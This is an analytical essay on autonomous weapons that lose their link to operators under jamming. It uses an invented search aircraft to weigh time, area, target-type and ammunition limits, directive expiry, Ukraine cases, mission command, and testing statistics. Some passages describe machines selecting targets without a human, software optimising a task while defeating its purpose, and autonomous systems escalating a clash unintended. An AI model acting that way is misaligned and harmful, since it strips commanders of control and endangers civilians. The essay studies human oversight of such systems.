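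For the search aircraft, a directive might read: "If no valid signal arrives for 10 seconds, attack a vehicle only if the operator has approved it, the camera has tracked it continuously, and the approval has not expired. Otherwise make the weapons safe, continue the search until minute 38 and return." It would include the commander's name, the reasons for the directive, the forecasts behind it and an expiry date. Investigators could then see who accepted which risk, which would be hard to learn from a value in a configuration file.

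The medical comparison has weak points. A patient who writes a directive mostly risks their own life, whereas a commander risks other people's. A doctor at the bedside can see that the situation differs from the one the patient imagined, while the aircraft only tests whether the listed conditions hold. Patients can usually change their minds for as long as they are able to decide, but a commander who does so at minute 30 cannot tell the aircraft. Devitt's idea is a good way to make people think early and sign for the result. It does not improve their foresight, so the directive's safety still depends on the limits they write into it.

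### Time, area, type and number

Machines should carry encoded boundaries, abort rules, constraints on target recognition, and conditions for continuing, rerouting, waiting or engaging, according to recent analysis published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. Four kinds of limit matter most, and they serve different purposes.

If the invented aircraft had permission to search and select throughout the jamming, about 16 of the 19 vehicles it flagged would not be launchers. A time limit reduces correct and wrong flags by the same proportion. If the permission lasted two minutes instead of 13, there would be two or three wrong flags instead of 16, but the share of correct flags would stay at 16%. A smaller search area has the same effect, unless the planners pick ground with more launchers or fewer lorries, such as a military depot.

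A limit on target type can change the share of targets that are right. The planners might let the aircraft attack a flagged vehicle only if a second sensor picks up an air-defence radar beside it. Suppose there is a radar switched on beside half the launchers and one in a hundred of the wrongly flagged vehicles. The aircraft would find, on average, 1.5 launchers and 0.16 wrong vehicles that pass this test in the part of the square it searches under jamming. About nine in ten of its targets would be right, but half the launchers would escape. An enemy who learned the rule would switch the radars off, although this would also make it harder for the launchers to shoot at the jets.

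Limiting the number of missiles caps the damage. With the original detector and two missiles, the aircraft would hit 1.7 wrong vehicles on average, which is dreadful but far fewer than 16. Of the four limits, only this one still works if the planners were wrong about everything else, because the aircraft has to stop firing when it runs out of missiles, even if its map, clock or classifier is wrong.

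### How long a permission lasts

All four limits rest on facts that somebody checked at a certain time, and the facts go out of date. A simple model shows how quickly. Suppose the danger area around a target is empty when the operator last looks, and civilians then arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that nobody has arrived after *t* hours is

e^(−rt)

If the commander tolerates a risk *p* that someone has arrived, the permission lasts until

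t = −ln(1 − p) / r

With one arrival every two hours on average (*r* = 0.5) and a tolerated risk of 5%, this gives 0.0513 / 0.5 = 0.103 hours, or about 6 minutes. The rates in the table are invented.

| Place | Arrivals | Permission lasts, at 5% risk | Risk after 13 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote desert | One in five days | 6 hours | 0.2% |
| Quiet farmland | One in two hours | 6 minutes | 10% |
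| Village road | Four an hour | 46 seconds | 58% |
| Busy road | Sixty an hour | 3 seconds | Almost 100% |

Suppose the operator on the invented flight approves an attack on a launcher in quiet farmland at minute 26, having checked that nobody is near it. The jamming starts a minute later. The permission lasts until about minute 32. The risk would be under 2% for an attack at minute 28 and 10% for one at minute 39. A directive could therefore let the aircraft act on an approval for up to six minutes after the operator gives it.

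The information about ground the aircraft has not yet reached is older, because it comes from the reconnaissance before take-off. Even if that reconnaissance ended at minute 0, a permission based on it expired at about minute 6, about 21 minutes before the link was jammed. The jamming then stopped the operator from updating the already outdated information by looking at each vehicle before approving an attack.

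The permission ends sooner when it covers several targets. If the aircraft may attack three launchers, each with its own danger area in the same farmland, the combined rate is 1.5 an hour. If the 5% tolerance applies to the whole flight, the permission then lasts about two minutes.

The model leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make it too optimistic. It assumes that the operator missed nobody in the last look. A 3% chance that they missed somebody cuts the six minutes to two and a half, and a 5% chance cuts them to zero. The camera on this aircraft cannot pick out people on foot from search height, so a glance from that height would not count as a look. Arrivals are also rarely random. People come home from work at similar times, refugees travel in groups, and rescuers run towards the site of a first strike. The rate *r* is also only an estimate, and if the true rate is twice as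 high, the risk after six minutes is nearly 10%. However, the model overstates the risk when it counts a person who drove through and left as still there.

The target can also change after the commander approves an attack. Tan describes a swarm of drones sent against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on that particular formation, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Tan says that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement. If such formations stay together for an hour on average and break up at random, there is a 28% chance that one will scatter within 20 minutes. A directive can cover this case by stating that the approval ends when the formation scatters, provided the drones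 can recognise that it has.

No law sets the tolerated risk at 5%. The formula also does not show how many people would be hurt or how much military advantage the strike would bring, and proportionality depends on both. It does give planners an expiry time they can defend and a reason to ask for better figures.

Software that recommends targets needs expiry times too. A headquarters can lose its connection to the drones and satellites that feed its database, and the map on the screen may look the same. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted that, it would have to specify what such software does when its data stop arriving. The software could withdraw a recommendation once the newest supporting image passes its expiry time, instead of leaving the reviewer to notice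 the image's date.

### When the link comes back

Suppose the jamming lifts at minute 33 and the aircraft receives a valid signal, but the operator has seen nothing for six minutes. The Modern War Institute article proposes an asymmetric rule for such cases: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Under this rule, a machine should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it weakens, and regain it only after new evidence has built up.

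For the search aircraft, the first valid message might restore only pictures and status reports. After 60 seconds of unbroken contact, the operator could resume steering. Approvals from before the jamming would stay cancelled until the operator had looked at each vehicle again. This would prevent a brief gap in the jamming from reviving an approval based on a six-minute-old picture.

An enemy can exploit the delay, though. If ten seconds of silence make the weapons safe and a minute of clear contact is needed to free them, a jammer that transmits for ten seconds in every minute will keep them safe for the whole flight. Jamming only a sixth of the time also makes the jammer harder to find. A shorter delay reduces this problem but leaves the operator less time to regain situation awareness.

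### Ukraine

Ukraine provides the largest body of experience with jammed weapons, though much of it is reported second-hand. Qubit's *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében* (Hungarian for "Autonomous weapons in the army of the future") cites data from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, according to which Ukraine loses some 10,000 drones a month, mostly to jamming. The article also reports, without naming a source, that operators who steer by the drone's camera hit 40–60% of their targets in good conditions in 2023, but fewer than 20–30% in heavily jammed sectors by mid-2024. Some operators lost the picture a few hundred metres before the target, and the drone then flew on blind until it crashed or wandered until its battery ran out.

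One way to keep the operator connected is to replace the radio link with a cable. In spring 2024 Russia began to use drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them, up to 20 km long, which radio jamming does not affect. The operator sees the target until the moment of impact and can still turn the drone away, so the human role is the same as with a perfect radio link. But the fibre leads back to the people who launched the drone, and Ukrainian units have several times followed fibres to Russian drone bases and destroyed them with rockets. The fibre can also cost $500, and its weight means the drone can carry fewer explosives or sensors.

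Qubit's description of fibre as a dead end seems too strong. The Cipher Brief prices a cheap attack drone at $400. If a quarter of these drones hit under jamming, each hit costs $1,600. If fibre brings the hit rate back to half, each hit costs $1,800 and takes two flights instead of four. On these rough figures, fibre costs about the same and keeps a person in charge of the attack, at least against targets within 20 km.

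The other option is to let the machine fly the last stretch on its own. The operator picks out a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it after the picture drops out. At 25 metres a second, the final 300 metres take 12 seconds. Nobody can call off the attack in that time, and the software may lock on to another vehicle that passes in front. But a person chose the target, using a picture that is only seconds old when the drone hits. On the village road with four arrivals an hour, the chance that somebody arrives in those 12 seconds is about 1.3%.

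This more modest use of autonomy appears to be more common. According to The Cipher Brief, full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine, and most systems use autonomy to guide the final approach, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions. The Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, is a partial exception. It is designed to destroy incoming drones, which have nobody aboard, without a person approving each target.

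Reports that drones choose their own targets are harder to judge. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) states that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, but gives no example of a drone having done so. The table lists the better-known cases as Tan describes them, including some from outside Ukraine.

| System | Reported ability without an operator's control | Who chose the target | Basis |
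|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Adjust course, identify and rank targets, detonate on impact | Operators selected the final target groups on their screens | A documented attack, though the software's share in it is less certain |
| Switchblade 600, American | Pursue a selected target after the link fails | The operator | A design feature of earlier versions |
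| V2U, Russian | Find, select and attack targets | Possibly nobody | Ukrainian intelligence, which is a party to the war |
| Kargu-2, Turkish, used in Libya | Attack convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection | Disputed | A UN report of 2021; the manufacturer disputes that the drone was fully autonomous |
| Altius 600 and 700, American | Carry out a whole mission | The operator, who decides on each attack | The manufacturer's marketing and a 2023 interview with its chief executive |

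A manufacturer that wants a contract may exaggerate what its drone can do alone, and one whose drone appears in a UN report may play it down. Tan warns that contractors will describe products in whatever terms win the sale. Outsiders can seldom check these claims, because a burnt-out lorry looks the same whether a person or a program selected it. They would need the drone's log, which may not have survived. There is therefore good evidence from Ukraine that jamming pushes armies towards machine guidance after a person has chosen the target, but much weaker evidence about how often machines choose the target.

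### Does jamming make autonomy necessary?

Many people in and around armed forces think a machine should be allowed to decide alone when it loses its link. Qubit describes autonomous weapons as a military necessity for this reason. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine is in line with this view. In Britain, officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and one of them, quoted by Semafor, argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Ukraine has a further reason, which is a shortage of soldiers. The Cipher Brief reports that the country's front-line units have only 50–60% of their authorised strength, and that its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to take drone operators off the battlefield and ultimately achieve full autonomy.

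If weapons are barred from attacking when their link is jammed, the enemy has more reason to jam them. A single transmitter on a lorry can then protect all the launchers in an area, which can keep firing at people.

The danger depends on the rate at which civilians arrive multiplied by the time since anyone last looked. An artillery shell is in the air for perhaps 40 seconds, and the chance that a civilian arrives on the village road in that time is about 4%. For an aircraft that spends 13 minutes over remote desert, the chance is 0.2%. The opposing view is that a force should not send a weapon it cannot recall into a place where the facts change quickly. Taken literally, this would forbid artillery, since nobody can call back a shell. The view is right about villages and long losses of contact, but wrong if it means that the loss of recall is decisive by itself.

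A jammed drone must steer itself, and often it must finish an attack a person has ordered, but it does not follow that it must also choose what to attack. In Ukraine, fibre-optic control cables and automatic guidance over the last stretch of flight have met much of the need without letting the drone choose its target. The argument from necessity is strongest for defence against massed drones, where people react too slowly and the targets are uncrewed, and for mobile targets deep in jammed territory that no one can find in advance. With those mobile targets, however, the situation also changes fastest and the software gets the least help.

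The weapon's effectiveness matters more here than what the adversary cares about. With its present detector, the search aircraft would be wrong about five of every six vehicles it selected. It would fire most of its missiles at lorries and leave most of the launchers intact, so even a commander indifferent to the law would have little reason to use it that way. A detector that was right nine times in ten would change the military argument, but the moral objection that a person should choose each target would remain.

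International rules are unlikely to settle the question soon. According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats removed several requirements from the draft UN text in Geneva in September 2026. One would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, which is hardly possible without a link. Another would have required autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable. A state that wants to rely on limits set before launch needs weapons with those qualities, so dropping both requirements weakens the case for trusting such limits.

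For the invented flight, the evidence favours a middle setting. The aircraft may finish an attack on a vehicle that the operator approved, if the camera has kept it in view and less than six minutes have passed. It may attack nothing else, but it keeps searching and recording. On average, about three launchers will survive in the part of the square that nobody could watch. The commander has to plan for those launchers by delaying the jets, sending them around that part, or accepting the risk to their crews.

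## Commanding by intent instead of controlling each step

An order that lets an aircraft finish one approved attack within six minutes is very narrow. Officers usually give people more freedom. They explain an operation's purpose and let subordinates choose the method, partly because radios fail and plans go wrong. Some researchers want commanders to direct machines the same way.

### Purpose, limits and trust

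Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to subordinates. The U.S. Army's mission command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), traces the idea to the Prussian army's reforms after its defeat by Napoleon at Jena. The reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and could respond faster if they had the authority to decide. The German army wrote the approach into its regulations in 1888.

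An order of this kind starts with the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose, general method and desired result. A commander who sent a crewed aircraft over the invented 10 km by 10 km square might say, "Make it safe for the jets to cross at minute 35, and keep fire away from the farms." At minute 25 the pilot finds a launcher under a bridge while refugees are crossing it. Even without a rule about bridges, the pilot can wait for them to pass, because the jets are still ten minutes away. If an earlier instruction, such as a fixed search route, no longer makes sense, under the doctrine the pilot should depart from it to achieve the purpose.

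The U.S. Army lists seven principles for commanding by intent: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commanders should decide how much freedom to give subordinates based on the risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity, the level of training, and how much they and their subordinates trust and understand each other. They can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do.

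### What "meaningful human control" usually includes

The rival idea, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate over banning autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the rule on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase in 2013. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate its absence with the example of a person who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on, knowing nothing about the targets.

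Definitions differ, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on two earlier reviews to list four elements that most of them share:

- operators have the training, and get clear enough information from the system, to make informed decisions;
- operators can intervene to change the system's settings, switch it off or stop an attack, and have time to do so;
- designers and testers have made sure that the system behaves predictably and reliably;
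- people are accountable for the system from its design to its retirement.

Experts disagree about how strictly to read the list, especially on intervention. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, demanded that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort any attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that this would outlaw even the sling and the catapult. In their view, a missile that its crew cannot recall is still under meaningful control if the crew know how it will behave and have enough information to judge that the attack is lawful.

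### The argument for command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Kate Devitt coined that phrase for her advance control directives, but Hepworth and colleagues tie it to mission command, which armies already use to let people act on their own within a commander's intent. They argue that armed forces cannot count on a constant link to their machines, and that close control gives up the speed that autonomy offers. They conclude that a machine could also act on its own within a commander's intent, provided that people have set its limits and tested it within them.

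The point about links is correct, as jamming in Ukraine confirms. But it counts only against definitions of control that require someone to be able to intervene at every moment, and Horowitz and Scharre's does not. Commanding by intent also needs a great deal of communication, though mostly before launch. Hepworth and colleagues make communication one of their three main requirements. The commander must learn what the machine can do, and the machine must acknowledge the intent and present its plan. Jamming is therefore a good reason to settle more before launch, but it does not show whether commanders should set a broad purpose or a list of permitted acts.

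In simulations around 2020, DARPA and the US Army put soldiers in charge of swarms of highly autonomous robots. According to Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*, the soldiers constantly interrupted the robots, which slowed them down. One expert said that waiting for a person to look at a picture and press "fire" was "an eternity at machine speed". But the simulated world was far simpler than a real battlefield. Nearly every interruption just causes delay when software has no trouble recognising targets, but on the invented flight, where five out of six alerts are wrong, an interruption usually corrects a mistake.

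Speed can also be dangerous. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* summarises an article co-written by the retired American general David Petraeus, which warns that two sides' autonomous systems could escalate a clash within minutes without any commander intending it. Speed matters less when a search aircraft's operator has a minute to decide.

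### Do armies really delegate?

Armies delegate less than their manuals suggest. The Australian Army's *From Tools to Teammates*, a 2021 study by Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, draws on interviews with Australian officers. One said that "mission command and micromanagement tend to go hand-in-hand", and another that the army has good doctrine but few officers who practise it. Others thought mission command was alive and well. The general in charge of the US Army's training and doctrine said that many American soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis.

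Technology is part of the reason. Commanders once had to trust subordinates because they could not reach them during a battle. Digital links and live video now let senior officers intervene in what a small unit is doing, and many do. AI could make this worse. According to a 2025 paper listed in Air University's *Mission Command*, integrating AI may erode subordinates' initiative. A force that controls its own people this closely is not an obvious model for letting machines decide for themselves.

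Under the doctrine, commanders are also supposed to give more freedom to subordinates whose competence they have seen and whose judgement they trust. By the same reasoning, a machine with a short record, working where the law is hard to apply, would be given little freedom. The practice of delegating to people therefore supports delegating to machines only as far as the machines meet the same conditions.

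### Which principles carry over

Bunker's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020) examines each of those conditions. AUSA, the US Army's professional association, summarises the paper as saying that mission command concerns only people because no military theorist had imagined armed robots. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce Bunker's grades for six principles but raise four of them. Their comparison leaves out competence, a principle Bunker thought machines could meet.

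| Principle | What it asks of a subordinate | Bunker's grade for machines | Grade from Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Rely on the commander, and earn the commander's reliance | No | No |
| Shared understanding | See the problem and the purpose as the commander does | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Pursue the purpose when the plan no longer fits | Yes and no | Yes |
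| Mission orders | Find a way to achieve a stated result | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Act without waiting for orders, but within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Take risks that serve the mission | Yes | Yes |

"Functional confidence" means that a commander can come to rely on a machine within set limits, although the machine cannot trust anyone in return. The machine would hold a working model of the mission, including its aims and constraints, without understanding them as a person does. This is a reasonable answer to the lack of mutual trust, because calibrated trust doesn't require loyalty from the machine, and crews already rely on autopilots without it.

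The upgrade for shared understanding is harder to accept. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has measured, formalised or defined the machine's side of shared understanding. Without a definition, no test can confirm the "yes". The agreed "yes" for risk acceptance also needs qualifying. A machine can calculate a risk better than a tired officer, but it has nothing to lose, so the commander is still the one who accepts the risk.

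### A casualty, a fallen tree and a dead radio

The revised grades rest partly on advances in AI and partly on a fictional story about an unarmed ground vehicle. In the story, a soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander tells the vehicle in ordinary language to take the soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly hidden one, and a slow, well-hidden one that might drain the vehicle's battery.

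The commander chooses the partly hidden route and adds conditions. The vehicle must put concealment before speed, report if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit, and notify the commander with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time. It repeats the mission back and sets off. When it raises more dust than expected, it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the travel time, and sends a short report. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best way round adds 7%. The vehicle tries to notify the commander, but the message fails. It takes the detour at once, and the commander approves it partway through.

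The table sketches how engineers might turn that order into conditions a computer can check, and a case that each condition would miss.

| What the commander wants | A condition the vehicle can check | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Save the soldier | Reach the hospital within the allowed time | The soldier dies on the way, and the vehicle keeps taking risks to be on time |
| Stay hidden, even if that is slower | Choose the path with the lowest estimated exposure that meets the time limit | The hidden path leads the enemy to another unit |
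| Hear about long detours | Compare the time each detour adds with 5% of the trip | Three detours of 4% each add 12%, and none triggers a message |
| Hear about danger | Compare estimated exposure with a limit | The enemy has a new sensor that the estimate leaves out |

On a 40-minute trip, those three detours would delay the soldier by almost five minutes without the commander hearing about any of them. Engineers can easily fix this by counting the total delay, once somebody thinks of it. A human driver wouldn't need the fix, because they would know why the commander set the limit.

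In Petraeus's article, as Hvylya summarizes it, commanders should set limits much like those for a lost link, but also specify what the system should do in situations nobody anticipated. Since those situations can't be listed in advance, the instruction has to be a default, such as stopping, returning home or doing whatever seems to serve the purpose best.

The story uses the most permissive default, in which the vehicle gains the freedom to relax a constraint when the link fails. Under the Modern War Institute's rule for lost links, a machine would instead lose permissions at once. The permissive default makes sense for an ambulance, because waiting by the tree could kill the passenger, and a detour does little harm if the commander turns out to disagree. But if the invented aircraft relaxed its six-minute limit to protect the jets and launched a missile, the commander could not undo the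 strike by objecting afterwards. The designers of an armed machine therefore have to separate preferences, which the machine may trade against one another, from limits that it may not cross for any purpose.

The story works as an illustration, which is how Hepworth and colleagues present it. But because they wrote the ending, it is not evidence that a real vehicle would have made as good a choice.

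### What a subordinate brings to an order

Software can follow the wording of a task and still defeat its purpose. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary by Peter Layton, describes machine learning as optimising a task while "unconcerned about what the task is". One of Layton's examples is Lavender, software the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify people it believed to be linked to Hamas. Foot soldiers were the easiest to find quickly and came to dominate the target lists, although senior commanders mattered more. The military may have wanted this, so the case doesn't prove that software distorted anyone's intent. Still, such drift is to be expected when a system counts targets without being able to weigh their importance.

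Language models have narrowed this gap. A current model, told to save a soldier who then dies, could probably work out that the mission had changed. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describes directing dozens of AI agents as a hobby to find underpriced computer hardware. The agents work within a stated intent even when Nichols is out of reach. They learned to do so only after they had failed repeatedly and the orders had been refined, which is tolerable when a mistake means a bad purchase.

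Nichols also wants commanders to qualify agents task by task, because a machine that has done something very hard may still fail at the easy version, which would be unusual for a sergeant. In tests by the evaluator METR, the model Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. Agents that fill gaps in their orders by inference are also harder to test, because testers can read a written rule but have to try many cases to discover how an agent tends to infer.

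A human subordinate can also refuse. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and a pilot who sees that the "military depot" on the target list is a market can turn back. Designers can build prohibitions into a machine, which has the advantage of never getting frightened or angry. But a prohibition covers only what its designers described, and someone with access to the settings can remove it. If a commander sends twelve pilots to attack the market, each can decide separately whether to refuse, whereas twelve aircraft with the same software would all make the same decision.

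People, unlike machines, can also be punished. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemies were approaching, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

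Ramos concludes that machines compute but do not judge, and that they should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat, though they may be suitable for open ocean or high altitude. The incident supports only part of this, because human judgement failed when every source of information agreed, and Ramos accepts that software flagging contradictions might have helped. The stronger lesson, from what happened next, is that someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to take care over it that a machine lacks.

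### The chain of human decisions

Hepworth and colleagues reply that responsibility never disappears. People design a machine, test it, approve it, write its orders and send it out, so a chain of human decisions always leads to its deployment. They would also place accountability with the whole military unit and its established procedures, not only with the person at the controls. Nichols agrees that an agent cannot be held accountable as a person can, and concludes that commanders must own all the authority and risk.

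This answers the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it does less to address the fear that nobody would be at fault. The search aircraft could destroy a crane lorry and kill its driver even though the engineer reported the known errors, the tester followed the plan, the lawyer approved the stated use and the commander kept within it. Criminal law offers limited help. It can hold commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but a machine commits no crime. Prosecutors would probably have to show that the commander was personally reckless in launching the aircraft.

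Whether the launch was reckless depends on what the commander could have foreseen. DKI APCSS argues that the ethical problem is that the machine's behaviour may be too hard to predict, not that the machine lacks responsibility. If people cannot reliably understand a system in a given setting, they may not lawfully use it there. Hepworth and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to predict everything such a machine will do. They would instead shape its choices with constraints and preferences that match the legal, ethical and military considerations behind the commander's own decisions.

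That reply is fair about constraints. Commanders can't predict everything a lieutenant will do either, and a tested limit on area or time holds whatever the software decides within it. But preferences offer no such guarantee, so the reply doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen cases or the missing ability to refuse.

*Command Responsibility* (2021) suggests that commanding by intent can be compatible with meaningful human control. It defines such control by what a commander must be able to do: understand the weapon's abilities and limits and explain them to the troops, restrict at least when and where it operates, and investigate the causes when it does something unexpected. A commander could meet all three conditions without a communications link to the weapon during the attack.

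### One launcher, judged both ways

At minute 30 of the hypothetical flight, with the link jammed, the aircraft finds a launcher that no person has seen. The table shows how the four common elements of control apply to an attack on the launcher, alongside what command would require.

| Element | Under meaningful human control | Under meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|
| Training and information | Missing: the operator knows the detector's habits but cannot see this vehicle | The commander knew the habits and the likely traffic before launch |
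| Means and time to intervene | Missing: no order gets through | Limits on board take the place of intervention |
| Predictable, reliable behaviour | Depends on tests under jamming | The same tests, and others for cases that the orders don't cover |
| Accountability | Designers, approvers and users answer for their parts | The same, and the commander answers for the wording of the intent |

The two columns differ mainly on information and intervention during the attack. A strict reading of control forbids the strike. Horowitz and Scharre's looser reading might allow an attack on a vehicle that the operator approved at minute 26, because the operator had enough information then. That reading would be much harder to apply to the new launcher, since nobody has made an informed decision about that target.

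Commanding by intent, or mission command, doesn't determine what the aircraft may do at minute 30. *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, a Cipher Brief column by Joey Gagnard, offers two sample orders for an autonomous system. One is to find the enemy within a defined area. The other, for intense fighting where no civilians are present, is to "identify and destroy targets" there. Both orders delegate a task under a commander's intent and leave responsibility with the commander, but only the second lets the machine choose whom to attack. A commander who programs the aircraft to hold fire without a link is also practising mission command.

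Intent is better suited to directing the hypothetical aircraft's search than its missiles. Under jamming, the aircraft could abandon its fixed search pattern and look first along the roads near the jets' path, since a bad guess would waste only search time. Its permission to fire should stay as narrow as before, and the software should have no authority to add targets, even if adding one would serve the commander's purpose well.

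## How tests, exercises and operations feed back into the system

Even a narrow permission to fire depends on measured or guessed figures, such as how often the detector mistakes a lorry for a launcher or how long farmland stays empty. Some will prove wrong, and the enemy will change others. Whether the next flight goes better depends on who learns of the error and what they can change.

### From one refusal to a new legal review

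In a feedback loop, information about what happened reaches someone who can change what happens next. At minute 13 of the invented flight, the operator rejected the civilian crane lorry as a target. The table follows this case through five loops of increasing length.

| Loop | What people record | Who receives it | What they can change | Where the loop breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction during the mission (seconds to minutes) | The refusal, the lorry's position and the reason | The aircraft and the next operator | Whether the aircraft flags this lorry again | At the shift change, or when jamming starts |
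| Debrief (hours) | Video, logs, the operator's reasons and surprises | Crew, commander and engineers | The next briefing, the search route, the triggers | Nobody finds out what the vehicle really was |
| Incident report (days to weeks) | The error, the conditions, the software version and the number of flights | Other units with the same detector | Warnings, procedures, limits on use | Units fear blame, or file the report where others cannot find it |
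| Software update (weeks to months) | Images with confirmed labels, and errors for each type of vehicle | Engineers and the supplier | The detector and its thresholds | The labels are wrong, or the contract keeps the data from the people who need them |
| Renewed weapons review (months) | Changes since the last review, new test results, incidents | Lawyers and approving officials | The permitted uses, or whether to use the system at all | Nobody tells the lawyers that something has changed |

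The quick feedback loops can change much less than the slow ones. A refusal protects one lorry from one aircraft, whereas retraining the detector could protect crane lorries from every aircraft that uses it. But an update may take months, and until then each flight will produce about 32 alerts for crane lorries. Warning every crew the next morning takes almost no effort and provides some protection in the meantime.

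Often somebody in an organisation has the right information, but it never reaches the person who could use it. This happened with the 2019 observations of the site in Minab and with the known fault in USS Gettysburg's identification system.

Logs can also fail simply because they are split across systems. Executive Gov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* summarises a 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency, on obstacles to monitoring AI after deployment. These include fragmented logs, gradual declines in performance that are hard to detect, and too few ways to share information about incidents. On the invented flight, the aircraft might record the detector's score, while the ground station records the operator's clicks and a chat program holds the reason for the refusal. If their clocks differ by 30 seconds, investigators may be unable to tell what the operator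 had seen before deciding.

Contracts also matter, because a supplier may hold the data engineers need for an update. In a review of how agencies buy AI, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Pentagon officials were not prepared to collect lessons because no policy required it. The missed lessons include which contract terms on data rights and testing worked.

A quick correction can also create a new danger. After the first Patriot shootdown in 2003, commanders sensibly wanted a second look before each shot and introduced a standby arrangement, but the change turned a routine order into permission to fire. An exercise with a false track might have revealed this before the second shootdown.

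### Testing people and machine together

Testing the detector alone cannot show how well the team will perform. Suppose the detector flags 95% of launchers, the link carries 95% of the alerts in time, and the operator correctly accepts 90% of those. The team then identifies only about 81% of the launchers it encounters, although each part scores at least 90% on its own.

Testers need the operators who will use the aircraft, with their usual training and other duties. They should place launchers, crane lorries and decoys at known positions so they can count missed targets as well as false alerts. They should also include a shift change, jam the link at a moment the crew cannot predict, and introduce faults such as a lost confirmation or a picture that is a minute old.

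Testers also have to measure the handovers. The log should record when the aircraft sent the alert, when the operator looked at it, when the operator decided, when the command arrived, and when the operator and the aircraft each registered who had control. Testers can pause a simulation to ask the operator what they think the aircraft is doing. They should score the quality of each decision as well as its speed, since an operator who approves everything will be fast. They should also report the slowest handovers, because a team with a good average may still run out of time in one case out of five.

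Testing how operators react to an unexpected fault takes many flights, because the faults have to be rare. Operators who meet a fault on every other flight will start to look for it, and will probably react faster than they would in war. If testers put a fault into only one flight in ten, they need 3,000 flights to observe 300 faults. At 40 minutes each, those flights would take 2,000 hours. Eight simulators running ten hours a day could complete them in 25 days, so the realistic choice is to collect the data in simulators and use a much smaller set of real flights to check that the simulators are accurate.

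### What 300 successes prove

Suppose the team gets through 300 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of this happening is

(1 − p)^300

Testers usually want 95% confidence, so they rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 1%. In general, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

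If a force flies 500 such missions a month and loses the link once on each, a 1% failure rate, which the test does not rule out, would mean about five failed handovers a month. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

The trials must also be independent, which is hard to arrange with people. If ten operators each do 30 trials, the results reflect the habits of only ten people. With a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same operator, the 300 trials contain about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the limit rises to nearly 4%. Showing the same picture to an unchanging detector 300 times counts as one trial.

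The result holds only for the conditions tested. If just 30 of the 300 trials involved jamming, the failure rate under jamming could still be as high as about 10%, even though no trial failed. If none took place in snow, the trials don't show how the system performs in snow. Enemies will look for and choose conditions in which the system does badly.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. They concerned battle management, which means deciding which aircraft, weapons and sensors should deal with which problem. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first, held in Las Vegas in April, where operators and software developers spent two weeks building prototypes together.

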